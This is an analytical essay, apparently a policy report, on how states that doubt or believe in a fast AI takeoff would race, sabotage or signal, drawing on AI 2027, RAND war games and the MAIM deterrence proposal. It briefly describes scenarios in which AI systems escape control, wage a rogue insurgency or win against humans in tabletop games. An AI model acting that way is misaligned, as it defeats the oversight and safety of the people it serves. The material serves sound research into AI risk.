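Stalin had to build a nuclear industry almost from nothing, and it took him four years. If a state lost a year to delay and then spent four years on construction, a leader working at triple speed would end up more than ten years of ordinary progress ahead. If China were the doubter, it could build faster because it already has frontier laboratories, trained engineers and data centres, though these would not reduce its dependence on chips.

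A state that doubts AI will take off fast and plans to mobilise late can calculate how long it can wait. If it can tolerate a lead of at most 18 months and starts six months behind, it has six months to act after the leader's research triples in speed, or three months after a fivefold speed-up. That time runs from when the leader accelerates, which may be well before the doubting state notices. Stalin ordered his crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, but the British report had reached Moscow almost four years earlier.

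## Scenarios and war games in which one side is slow to believe

No government has yet changed its mind about AI the way Stalin did about the bomb. Some researchers have therefore written detailed scenarios of how it could happen, and others have asked officials and experts to act it out in war games.

### What a scenario or a game can show

Scenario writers must decide who learns what, when they learn it and what they can do about it, details that a vague forecast can leave out. In a war game, people who did not write the scenario choose the moves. If well-informed players keep choosing the same move, such as stealing the rival's model, real officials will probably at least consider it.

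Scenarios and war games don't show how likely their events are. Adding detail makes a story more useful for thinking through a situation but less likely to come true as written. In the same way, the believer's whole chain of claims is less likely to be true than any single claim in it.

Games have other weaknesses. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a website about military affairs, organisers usually manage only a few runs, can't control most of the variables, and attract players who are keener to act than real officials are. Even a reaction that real committees would have one time in three has a 9 per cent chance of never appearing in six runs.

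Players' keenness to act is a particular problem for studying a power that doubts a fast takeoff. Players are unlikely to spend a game ignoring the rival, but Germany in 1942 and the Soviet Union before Hiroshima did little about their rivals' work on the atomic bomb.

### How China wakes up in *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. The China plot runs through the first half of the story.

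China's leader is at first a doubter and prefers factories to software companies. In mid-2026 hawks in the party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI. He makes Chinese AI companies share their research, and over the next year the best researchers join a group led by DeepCent. The state builds them a secure zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power station and sends more than 80 per cent of its new AI chips there.

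China's spies think they can steal OpenBrain's model weights, the file that contains a trained model, but probably only once. They wait for a better model and take Agent-2 in February 2027, when it is tripling the pace of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. The American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because DeepCent's secure zone has no outside connections. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

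The theft doesn't close the gap. By August 2027 AI has made algorithmic research 25 times faster at OpenBrain and 10 times faster at DeepCent, so the American lead grows by 15 months of ordinary progress every month. Chinese hawks want action against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips, while doves suggest another theft. China proposes an arms control treaty, but American diplomats don't take it up. Meanwhile, the White House has asked the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres.

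In this story, OpenBrain grasps what is happening before either government does, and Beijing does so more than a year before Washington. China's leader commits himself when OpenBrain's speed-up is still no more than twofold, so he needs less evidence than the Americans do. The White House understands only in August 2027, because its officials had found it easy to dismiss a doubling or tripling of research speed.

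The plot relies on three assumptions:

- **Persuasion.** Warnings from hawks are enough to change the leader's mind, without a public shock. This is the weakest assumption, because accurate warnings alone did not move Stalin to a crash programme.
- **Espionage.** China's spies can see inside OpenBrain, and its leaders believe what the spies report. Only about 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 American officials know what Agent-2 can do, so without spies China would remain a doubter for longer. Beria's distrust of his own British sources shows that good intelligence may not be enough.
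- **Chips.** China doubles its stock in a year, to the equivalent of three million of Nvidia's H100 chips, by smuggling, importing and making them. It still has only 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, which is why its mobilisation fails.

A slower timetable would weaken the third assumption. In *a 2032 takeoff story*, another online scenario, China is 15 years behind in lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. It pushes much harder to build its own machines once it realises it is falling behind. A chip industry is more useful to a state that reacts late if the takeoff is still several years away.

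### How 2026 compared with the story

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the story's timing as roughly their mode, the single most likely date, rather than their best estimate. Their medians were somewhat later. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and thought specific hypotheses were valuable even when a particular one was unlikely.

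In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions. Measures such as benchmark scores and computing power had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and most of the other predictions were on schedule. At the slower pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. If growth in computing power also slows, as the group expects, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The lead among the top American companies was at most two months, instead of the three to nine in the scenario.

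Those marks date from February, and events may have moved closer to the scenario since then. By the end of 2026 in the scenario, AI speeds up research on algorithms by a factor of 1.9, and the group judged that reality was behind. METR later gave an uncertain estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic. It covers overall progress, not just algorithms, but it makes the scenario's figure seem more plausible.

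The AI Futures Project graded only the predictions for 2025, so it did not grade the chapter in which China wakes up, most of which has not come true. China did not merge its AI companies or gather its chips in one place during 2026. Its new Five-Year Plan built on the AI+ programme, which, according to BISI's *Evaluating China’s AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan*, aims for 70 per cent penetration of AI devices, agents and applications in key sectors by 2027. Beijing held back most of the H200 chips that Washington had cleared for sale, whereas in the story China smuggles in all the chips it can. The closest China came to an awakening was the pressure on its companies to match Mythos, the state's stake in DeepSeek and the warnings in the party press.

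It may be too early to call the chapter wrong. If the whole story runs at 65 per cent of its original speed from April 2025, mid-2026 in the story corresponds to about February or March 2027. But this assumes China's leaders change their minds in step with the technology, and no evidence supports that.

The scenario also reached Chinese readers. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that mainstream coverage left out the race between China and the United States for superintelligence. The study could not determine whether a cautious writer, an editor or a censor was responsible, and it warns against drawing strong conclusions from the omission. A censor might cut the subject because the leadership takes it seriously or because it considers the idea foolish.

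ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines a less dramatic awakening. In one of its fictional futures, the Chinese company Z.ai releases a powerful model called GLM 6. The party decides that the model is not dangerous enough to suppress, but starts checking later models for hacking ability before licensing them. In another, a senior leader hints that companies should share breakout models to limit the harm those models could do in the wrong hands. In both, Beijing responds to a worrying new capability by tightening control over its own companies, which a government can do without deciding whether a takeoff is coming.

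### War games that begin from a shared premise

The longest-running game on the subject is Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has developed since 2019. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes it as a tabletop game with cards and dice, in which players act for governments and AI companies as the technology advances. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years, almost 200 hours of play. They found that races destabilised the simulated world, that companies and their governments struggled to align their interests, and that avoiding catastrophe depended on international cooperation.

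Forty-three games is a large number for this kind of research, but the findings depend on what the facilitators noticed and remembered. The people who designed the game were already worried about AI races, and they chose which dangers to include. Every team plays in the same simulated future, in which AI becomes very powerful, so no team can count on AI turning out like electricity. The game can therefore show how strong and weak believers treat each other, but it shows little about how a believer and a doubter would.

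In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as the American president's senior national security officials and spend two hours on a crisis, with a facilitator playing the national security adviser. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs across nine scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 hours of players' time, which works out at about 13 players per run. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the total in the hundreds. Girven says the exercises are meant for preparedness rather than prediction.

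Most of the published scenarios are about something other than a rival's progress. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs in which players faced a rogue AI and above all needed to know who or what was behind the attacks. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) covers ten runs with 119 participants, about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. Neither exercise set two powers with different expectations against each other, so neither provides evidence about the belief gap.

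### How players reacted to a claimed breakthrough

Two Moonshots is the RAND scenario closest to a sudden claim by a rival. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs, all of which open with American intelligence reporting that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for the government's help.

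China is the believer in this exercise, and the Americans have to decide whether to join it. Nobody played China, so the exercise shows only one side of the interaction. The players also had real disagreements that the organisers had not assigned to them.

The players questioned the claims without dismissing them, discussing whether AGI in 12 months was technically credible and whether the company had really built what it said. They wanted a government able to check such claims quickly and to work out whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Real officials might be less patient with the question, since participants in the two-hour "Day After AGI" exercise had agreed to take AGI seriously.

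Many players wanted to speed up American AI. They often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and they considered giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. A government could justify most of these steps without believing in AGI, so a rival would learn little from them about what Washington expected.

The players' beliefs made more difference when the options were dangerous. Those who thought AGI would give the first country a lasting advantage gave more serious thought to measures that could destabilise relations with China, and they wanted to act faster than the government's normal procedures allow. In the game Intelligence Rising, governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes turned to military action, according to Axios. Both results fit the earlier warning about a side that doubts at first and changes its mind too late to catch up. The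 next step in that direction would be deliberate sabotage, which proposals for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) try to turn into a deterrent.

Other players favored talks. They worried more about the safety of humanity than about falling behind China, and were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Two players who agreed that AGI was near could still recommend opposite policies because one feared China and the other feared the technology. Predd and colleagues do not describe this as a division between supporters and opponents of AI.

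These results are good evidence that expectations about advantage and control shape what officials recommend, but weaker evidence about which recommendation would prevail in a real crisis. The players worked from courses of action that their fictional staff had prepared, and a president who disagreed with the committee could ignore it.

### Giving the teams different beliefs

The AI Futures Project also runs tabletop games, and in at least two of them one power held unusual beliefs. In one, an American government that thought advanced AI extremely dangerous led an international pause, and the humans kept control easily. In the other, the organisers assigned China a similar fear, and China also refused to accept American dominance. The other players behaved as they thought their real counterparts would, and the AIs won easily.

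One player attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and could expect to win a race if talks failed, so China had nothing to offer it. China couldn't even win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose Washington. China also had little time, because the game began about nine months before superintelligence. At one point missile strikes destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power.

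These were single games, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly by seeking a deal earlier. Also, the unusual belief was about danger rather than takeoff speed. Still, the games suggest that a worried leader can slow a race more easily than a worried follower can, whatever the follower believes.

Nobody seems to have published an exercise that gave teams different beliefs about takeoff speed. A fairly simple one would show two teams the same evidence but give them different private briefings, one putting the chance of a fast takeoff at 50 per cent and the other at 10 per cent. Comparing games in which each team knows the other's briefing with games in which it has to guess would separate the effect of disagreeing from the effect of misjudging what the rival believes. Further games could lower the more doubtful team's figure to 3 per cent. With the invented numbers used earlier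 to extend RAND's model of an AI race, a team at 10 per cent should race if its rival does, and a team at 3 per cent should stay out.

The experiment would need dozens of games, and RAND has shown that running that many is possible. It would be harder to get players to feel real doubt. Players given a figure of 3 per cent may not believe it for long in a game plainly built around AGI.

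## Sabotage as a deterrent when the rival doubts decisive advantage

Some players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise seriously considered steps that could destabilise relations with China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the readiness to take such steps as a deterrent. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD), the threat of nuclear retaliation that helped keep the superpowers from attacking each other.

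### How MAIM is supposed to work

A rival that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it can dictate terms, and one that loses control puts everyone in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that either outcome threatens a state's survival, so the state will sabotage its rival's project before it is finished. If both powers understand this, neither will make an open bid for dominance.

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design the next generation. In their example, 10,000 copies of an AI each work at 100 times human pace. Even if this made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

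The responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and then wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. They also think a racing state could not protect itself in time, because putting the largest data centres underground would take several extra years and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars.

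They say MAIM already describes the situation between the AI powers. They also argue that governments should maintain it by agreeing in advance what each step on the ladder means, building large data centres far from cities, leaving them vulnerable and allowing some inspection. Their precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other's weapons. They want the standoff to buy time and do not expect it to last for decades.

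*Superintelligence Strategy* says MAIM can begin without a treaty, since "all that is necessary is that states collectively recognize their strategic situation". A power with the diffusion view will not recognise this situation, because it does not think a rival's laboratory could threaten its survival.

### Three premises

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy breaks the argument into parts that can be checked separately. In his scenario, the United States leads in developing artificial superintelligence (ASI) and China decides whether to attack, though he notes that the roles could be reversed. Russia may have even more reason to attack than China, because it has little hope of competing in AI.

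| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If China acts, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these figures gives MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of working as described. Delaney uses "disempowerment" to mean that the Communist Party falls or that China is no longer a great power.

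He has several reasons for thinking China would expect this. A small American lead could grow quickly once AI automated AI research, and a superintelligence that escaped American control would be no better for China than one that obeyed Washington. China also spies well on American laboratories, which guard their secrets badly. On the other hand, a few dozen surviving nuclear warheads might be enough to deter the United States whatever its AI could do. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could be working on other designs when the American one succeeds. Spies can also report what a laboratory has built without knowing how it will affect the balance of power.

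This premise may fail if takeoff is very fast, because China may not notice in time, or if it is very slow, because the United States may never gain a decisive advantage for China to fear. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months or years would leave enough time to react.

China might act because the United States could break any earlier promise once it was dominant. American developers could train their AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but Washington may not want that constraint. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* describes a credible commitment of this kind as the single biggest way to reduce the risk of a war caused by AI, but very hard to achieve. China might hold back because it fears retaliation, or because it expects to copy the leader cheaply. Striking another country's civilian AI companies is also far outside what governments now regard as normal,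 though that could change, just as aiming missiles at whole cities would have seemed absurd in 1930.

American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI too. But Washington may think Beijing is bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on. Hawks could also portray any compromise as surrender.

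The premise about disempowerment concerns what Beijing expects, so it can fail even if American believers in decisive advantage are right about the technology. A Politburo with the diffusion view would not attack, and American officials who knew this would have no reason to fear an attack. MAIM therefore does not protect a state that doubts decisive advantage, even if that state is in danger.

Delaney's 70 per cent chance that China would expect disempowerment is a forecast, which assumes that China's awareness will grow a great deal in the coming years. Chinese statements in 2026 describe much milder harms. When the security minister, Chen Yixin, warned about falling behind, he cited restricted technology and foreign control of standards. Lowering Delaney's figure to 30 per cent, and leaving his others unchanged, would reduce the chance that MAIM works to about 11 per cent.

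The premise is also either true or false, but a real government would only partly believe it. Beijing might put the chance of disempowerment at one in five, which would worry it but perhaps not enough to make it attack.

### How convinced a saboteur has to be

The invented numbers used to extend RAND's race model can illustrate how convinced a state has to be that takeoff will be fast and the prize decisive. Against a racing rival, a state has a 30 per cent chance of coming first if it does nothing and a 50 per cent chance if it races, but racing reduces its payoff by 2. First place is worth 5 + 95q more than second, where q is the probability the state assigns to a fast takeoff with a decisive prize.

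Now suppose the state can also sabotage its rival, which raises its chance of coming first by 50 points, to 80 per cent, and costs 20 in money, retaliation and risk of war. Sabotage is better than doing nothing if

0.5 × (5 + 95q) > 20

which holds when q is above about 37 per cent. But the state could race instead, so sabotage has to beat racing as well:

0.5 × (5 + 95q) − 20 > 0.2 × (5 + 95q) − 2

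This requires the prize to be worth more than 60, so q must be above about 58 per cent. As a state assigns a higher probability to a fast takeoff, it moves from indifference (below about 5 per cent) to racing, and then to sabotage.

The doubter, who gives the whole chain a 13.5 per cent chance, would gain about 9 from sabotage but lose 20. Its threat is therefore not credible, and a leader who knew its beliefs would ignore it. Even the believer, at 52 per cent, would slightly prefer racing. In this illustration, only a state more convinced than either would choose sabotage.

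The thresholds depend heavily on the numbers. The table shows how they move when one assumption changes.

| Change to the illustration | Sabotage beats doing nothing above | Sabotage beats racing above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 58% |
| Sabotage costs 10, down from 20 | 16% | 23% |
| Sabotage costs 35 | 68% | never |
| Sabotage adds 30 points to the chance of coming first, down from 50 | 65% | never |
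| Sabotage also removes the shared danger of 8 | 20% | 30% |

An expected loss of 20 from sabotage is a low figure if sabotage could lead to war. If a nuclear war would be ten times as bad as losing the most valuable race, a loss of 1,000, then a 2 per cent risk of one is already an expected loss of 20. Once the risk passes 3.2 per cent, even a state certain of a fast takeoff would rather race than sabotage.

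A state that cannot afford to race would go straight from doing nothing to sabotage. If racing cost it 20 instead of 2, it would make that switch when q reached 37 per cent. This agrees with Delaney's suspicion about Russia. Export controls could therefore bring China closer to sabotage by making racing more expensive.

The last row of the table covers the other reason to attack, fear that the rival will lose control of its AI. If the shared danger were 25 and sabotage removed it, sabotage would be worthwhile at any value of q. So a government could doubt that AI would ever make anyone dominant and still attack because it thought the leader was about to release an AI nobody could stop. Chinese warnings about losing control could therefore matter more for sabotage than Beijing's statements about who is winning. But the warnings would have to reflect a very strong fear, and China's treatment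 of its own laboratories has so far shown no sign of one.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a gloomier result. In its simplest model, a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Adding weapons of sudden and overwhelming power, or the possibility of striking first, makes the outcome worse. A country that expected sabotage to do it more harm than good would not be in a prisoner's dilemma, so the result applies when both rivals already expect to gain from sabotage.

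### Why a sudden shift in power tempts states to attack

A state may attack a rival merely because the rival is growing stronger. The political scientist Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traces such attacks to the commitment problem that Fearon described, which can cause a war even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

Suppose two states have a prize of 100 to divide this year and another next year. A war costs each side 20, and the winner takes all the prizes that remain. The declining state would win a war now 70 per cent of the time, so fighting is worth 120 to it. If its chance of winning will be 20 per cent next year, a war then would be worth nothing to it, and the rising state will not need to offer it anything. The declining state will therefore accept peace only if it gets 120 this year, but there is only 100 to divide. If its chance of winning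 will fall only to 60 per cent, it can count on 40 next year, so 80 this year is enough to keep it at peace.

The danger of preventive attack comes from a shift in power that is large and fast compared with the losses from fighting, so it depends directly on takeoff speed. A government that expects AI to spread over decades sees its position slipping slowly and can find a bargain worth making each year. Its neighbour may look at the same rival, expect its own position to collapse within months, and conclude that no offer would be good enough.

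Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), add that states usually choose whether to grow stronger. A state will not build a new weapon if its rival can see the work and would clearly attack to stop it, so there will be no war. War becomes likely when the work is hard to see, and a state may then attack a rival that isn't building anything, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. MAIM describes the peaceful case, in which each side can see what the other is doing.

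Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models a state that gradually receives imperfect intelligence about a rival's nuclear programme. The state has little reason to fight while the rival's success looks distant, but is tempted to fight when the intelligence suggests success is near.

In this work, states are unsure how far a programme has got but broadly agree about what a finished weapon would do. Rival AI powers may also disagree about what advanced AI would do. A state that doubts it would give a decisive advantage could know exactly how far the Americans had got and still see no reason to attack their programme.

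Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, apply this kind of reasoning to AGI and judge that the absolute probability of war is low. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their finding that war is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth, a decisive military advantage, rapid change and a lasting lead. These expectations make up nearly all of the believer's chain of claims.

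### The Chinese bomb and the Iraqi reactor

Two cases from the nuclear age show leaders deciding whether a rival's weapon would change enough to justify an attack.

President John Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be a disaster. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow negotiating a nuclear test ban, to find out whether Khrushchev would help stop the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstruct the debate in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

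The State Department planner Robert Johnson reached a different conclusion in April 1964. He argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change Asia enough to justify an attack that risked serious political damage and military danger. He thought China would remain exposed to a far larger American force and would probably be cautious. On 15 September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, although they would reconsider if war with China began for some other reason. China tested its bomb a month later. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but it used uranium, so a strike based on what they knew might well have missed an important part of the programme.

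Powell's theory fits this decision well. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons, so a few Chinese ones could not shift power enough to make war attractive. Kennedy and the planner disagreed about how much the same programme mattered. The planner's view prevailed, and events supported it, since China kept a fairly small arsenal for decades.

Israel made the opposite choice. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start running. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that an Iraqi bomb would threaten Israel's existence, and he knew that bombing a working reactor could spread radiation over the city. The heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services opposed the raid. Iraq was already at war with Iran and had no nuclear weapons, so it could do little to retaliate. The UN Security Council, including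 the United States, condemned the attack.

Begin strongly believed that the threat was decisive and had little to lose by acting on that belief, which are the two conditions a saboteur needs in the illustration. Whether the raid worked is disputed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) uses Iraqi sources to show that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. If she is right, Israel attacked partly because of a false alarm and helped create the threat it feared. An attack on a doubter's data centres might likewise convince the doubter that there was something worth racing for.

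Neither case closely resembles MAIM, in which China would be attacking a stronger nuclear power. In both, a nuclear power was considering an attack on a weaker country that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Burdette and Demelash find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One reason may be that a state with AGI knows what AGI can do, while other states have to guess. The believer could therefore be the attacker. It might race alone, reach AGI, and then strike the doubter just as the doubter started to mobilise.

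### Objections and replies

Some critics deny that a rival with nuclear weapons has much to fear. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection edited for RAND and Perry World House, Fearon argues that AGI would not enable anyone to disarm a well-prepared nuclear state. The attacker could not test its plan realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its command systems off any network. Even a country with a far better arms industry could not safely invade North Korea.

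Nuclear weapons weaken the case for sabotage because they reduce what the rival stands to lose and make attacking more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that dominance comes in two degrees. With superintelligence, a state might find its enemies' submarines and escape nuclear deterrence, or it might only be able to cripple their infrastructure with cyberattacks while their missiles stayed in place. A nuclear power could reasonably fear the lesser degree of dominance, but it would be a weaker motive for attack because the victim would still have its missiles to bargain with.

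Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, thinks leaders' expectations of AGI matter more than its true effect. If a government believed that its rival was about to neutralise its missiles, it could attack out of fear, even if the feat was impossible. Mueller adds that China's leaders may not want to attack. They might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal the results and put them to better use, in which case sabotage would only damage what they hoped to steal.

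Another objection is that neither side can see clearly what the other is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to progress. Progress may instead come from better algorithms, which is why DeepSeek's January 2025 model surprised senior American officials. Spies may also be unable to keep up with rapid progress across many laboratories, and the spying itself could provoke a crisis. A state might attack because its rival bought chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, or it might miss a real breakthrough. Fear of being attacked by mistake could tempt each side to strike first.

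The belief gap makes both false alarms and missed breakthroughs more likely. If satellite photographs show a rival stockpiling chips, a believer will tend to suspect work on superintelligence even when there is none, while a doubter will tend to assume the chips are for cloud computing even when the rival is close to a breakthrough.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these are problems with any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM's inspections and agreed steps would reduce them. This is fair if both powers already fear each other's projects, but less convincing if one doubts the danger, because a state has little reason to let inspectors into its laboratories to prevent something it does not expect.

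It may also be unclear what would trigger an attack. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Delaney, compares MAIM with MAD and finds that, of seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, four are missing and three are doubtful. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts MAIM's account of the strategic situation but also finds its red lines unclear and impossible to monitor.

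Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, since most forecasts suggest it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that vague lines can work. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has shut down the power grid to test them. They also think it is a mistake to judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation, because sabotage stops the project directly, so the threat can deter even if nobody can prove who carried it out.

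Events in 2026 suggest the critics are right that the line would be blurred. Anthropic says it has crossed its own threshold for AI-driven progress while people still direct its research, and most of the best evidence is secret. A foreign government would have had to guess how close Anthropic was to a recursion. This does not refute MAIM, because Anthropic had not reached full autonomy, but it shows that a state could get most of the way there without crossing a line that a rival could identify.

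The most serious objection is escalation. A 2018 American nuclear policy document allowed for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, and Wildeford and Delaney note that China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a different objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, that a threat to destroy a programme may not persuade anyone to give it up, since the programme is lost either way. The reply is that threats would still slow a determined racer, push it towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. That may be true, but it is a weaker claim than saying no state would dare to bid for dominance.

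Some critics prefer making sabotage ineffective to threatening it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose to deter attacks by making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive them. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. In the illustration, cutting the effect of sabotage from 50 points to 30 makes sabotage worse than racing at any level of belief.

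Resilience works even if a state doesn't know what its rival believes. But a rival convinced that AI could bring decisive advantage may see new defences as preparation for a bid for dominance, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a heavily protected race would invite panic. A rival that doubts decisive advantage would hardly notice the same defences. Washington could therefore safely strengthen its data centres now if Beijing still has doubts, but starting after Beijing had changed its mind might be much more dangerous.

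### A leader who wrongly assumes indifference

MAIM can also fail if the rival becomes convinced that a lead would be decisive and the leader doesn't notice, because the leader is deterred only by an attack it expects. Suppose a leader is certain of a fast takeoff, so that first place is worth 100 more than second. If its rival holds back, the leader gains 10 from racing, after costs. If its rival sabotages it, the leader's chance of coming first falls from 70 to 20 per cent, and it loses 40 by racing. It should race only if it puts the chance of sabotage below 20 per cent. For the believer at 52 per cent, who gains much less from racing, the limit is about 3 per cent.

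A leader that puts the chance of sabotage at 5 per cent when it is really 50 would race and could expect to lose 15. It could easily make this mistake, because Chinese officials have spent years describing AI as a tool for factories and hospitals, and Mao and Stalin both belittled the atomic bomb in public while their scientists worked on one. American officials who expect an empty threat may also dismiss a real one as another "final warning".

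Delaney thinks the ladder would help, because China would probably begin with small acts of sabotage that showed how serious it was and left time to negotiate. This works if Washington understands who is responsible and why. An administration sure that Beijing is indifferent might blame criminals or ordinary spying, and carry on.

A state that comes to believe AI could give its rival a decisive advantage would also have to choose between deterring the rival and surprising it. To deter the rival, it has to announce that it now regards the rival's project as a threat to its survival, which gives the rival time to protect its data centres or strike first. Because a successful attack depends on secrecy, the government is likely to conceal its change of mind, even though deterrence requires the rival to know about it.

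The leader can make the opposite mistake and hold back for fear of sabotage by a skeptical rival that would never have attacked. This mistake does less harm, and a leader that was worried about losing control of its AI might not regret holding back.

Experts give leaders contradictory advice about whether to correct a rival's doubts. Delaney says supporters of MAIM should want China to be more concerned about a race to superintelligence, since an unconcerned rival would not deter anyone. Mueller advises a power that is ahead not to oversell AGI to a nervous rival, because the rival's expectations are what would drive it to attack. Clark describes a dilemma for people who work on AI policy. Explaining to leaders how powerful AI could become may make an attack more likely, but staying quiet leaves them uninformed. The US government has only limited control over whether a rival's doubts are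 corrected. Mueller points out that AI companies are louder than the government and have a strong incentive to promise a revolution because they want to attract investors.

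## What a rival learns when a state says it believes in AGI

A government can correct its rival's doubts about AI only if the rival believes what it says. A government gives up nothing by announcing that superintelligence is near, and the rival knows this, so what the rival learns from the announcement depends on what it thinks the government wants.

### When talk carries information

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it does not itself help or hurt the speaker and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a listener can learn from such talk. In its model, one player knows a fact and sends a message about it, and the other chooses a response that affects them both. The more their preferred responses differ, the less the message can convey.

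Suppose an American official has seen a secret model and knows how alarming it is on a scale from 0 to 1, where every value was equally likely beforehand. A Chinese official wants China's response to match the true figure, but the American wants it to be 0.1 stronger. The American is tempted to exaggerate every figure, so the Chinese official can't take a precise one at face value. At best, the American can convey whether the figure is above or below 0.3. The Chinese official responds to "high" with 0.65 and to "low" with 0.15, the averages of the two ranges. An American who knows that the figure is exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, halfway between them, and so gains nothing by lying. If the American instead wants a response 0.25 stronger, the American can't credibly convey anything.

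Whether believers in a fast takeoff should announce their belief depends on what they want. If they want a lead, they should hide it, because a sceptical rival is less likely to follow. If they want joint restraint, they should reveal it, because a rival won't give up much to avoid something it thinks is imaginary. If they want subsidies, they should exaggerate it. A rival that can't tell these motives apart will give less weight to whatever it hears. A remark that AI is a useful tool for factories could come from a doubter or from a believer concealing their view, and a claim that superintelligence is near could come from a frightened scientist or from someone selling AI.

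Statements that a state discounts change its beliefs slowly. In the illustrative race model, a state starts to follow a racing rival once it gives a fast takeoff about a 5 per cent chance. A state that starts at 2 per cent would need evidence 2.7 times as likely if a takeoff is coming as if it is not. Using the earlier figures for a company's announcement (90 per cent likely if a takeoff is near, 80 per cent if not), that would take nine independent announcements. Announcements by executives who court the same investors are not independent. A single study would be enough if its result were three times as likely with a takeoff coming as without one.

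A listener can also believe that a speaker is sincere but wrong. A Chinese official might conclude that American laboratories sincerely expect a takeoff, but attribute that belief to science fiction and to the kind of people who join laboratories. The official's own forecast would not change, but the official would now expect the Americans to race. The doubter at 13.5 per cent holds back only if it thinks its rival is less than about 80 per cent likely to race, so a sincere statement of belief could be enough to make it race.

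### Signals that a doubter would not pay for

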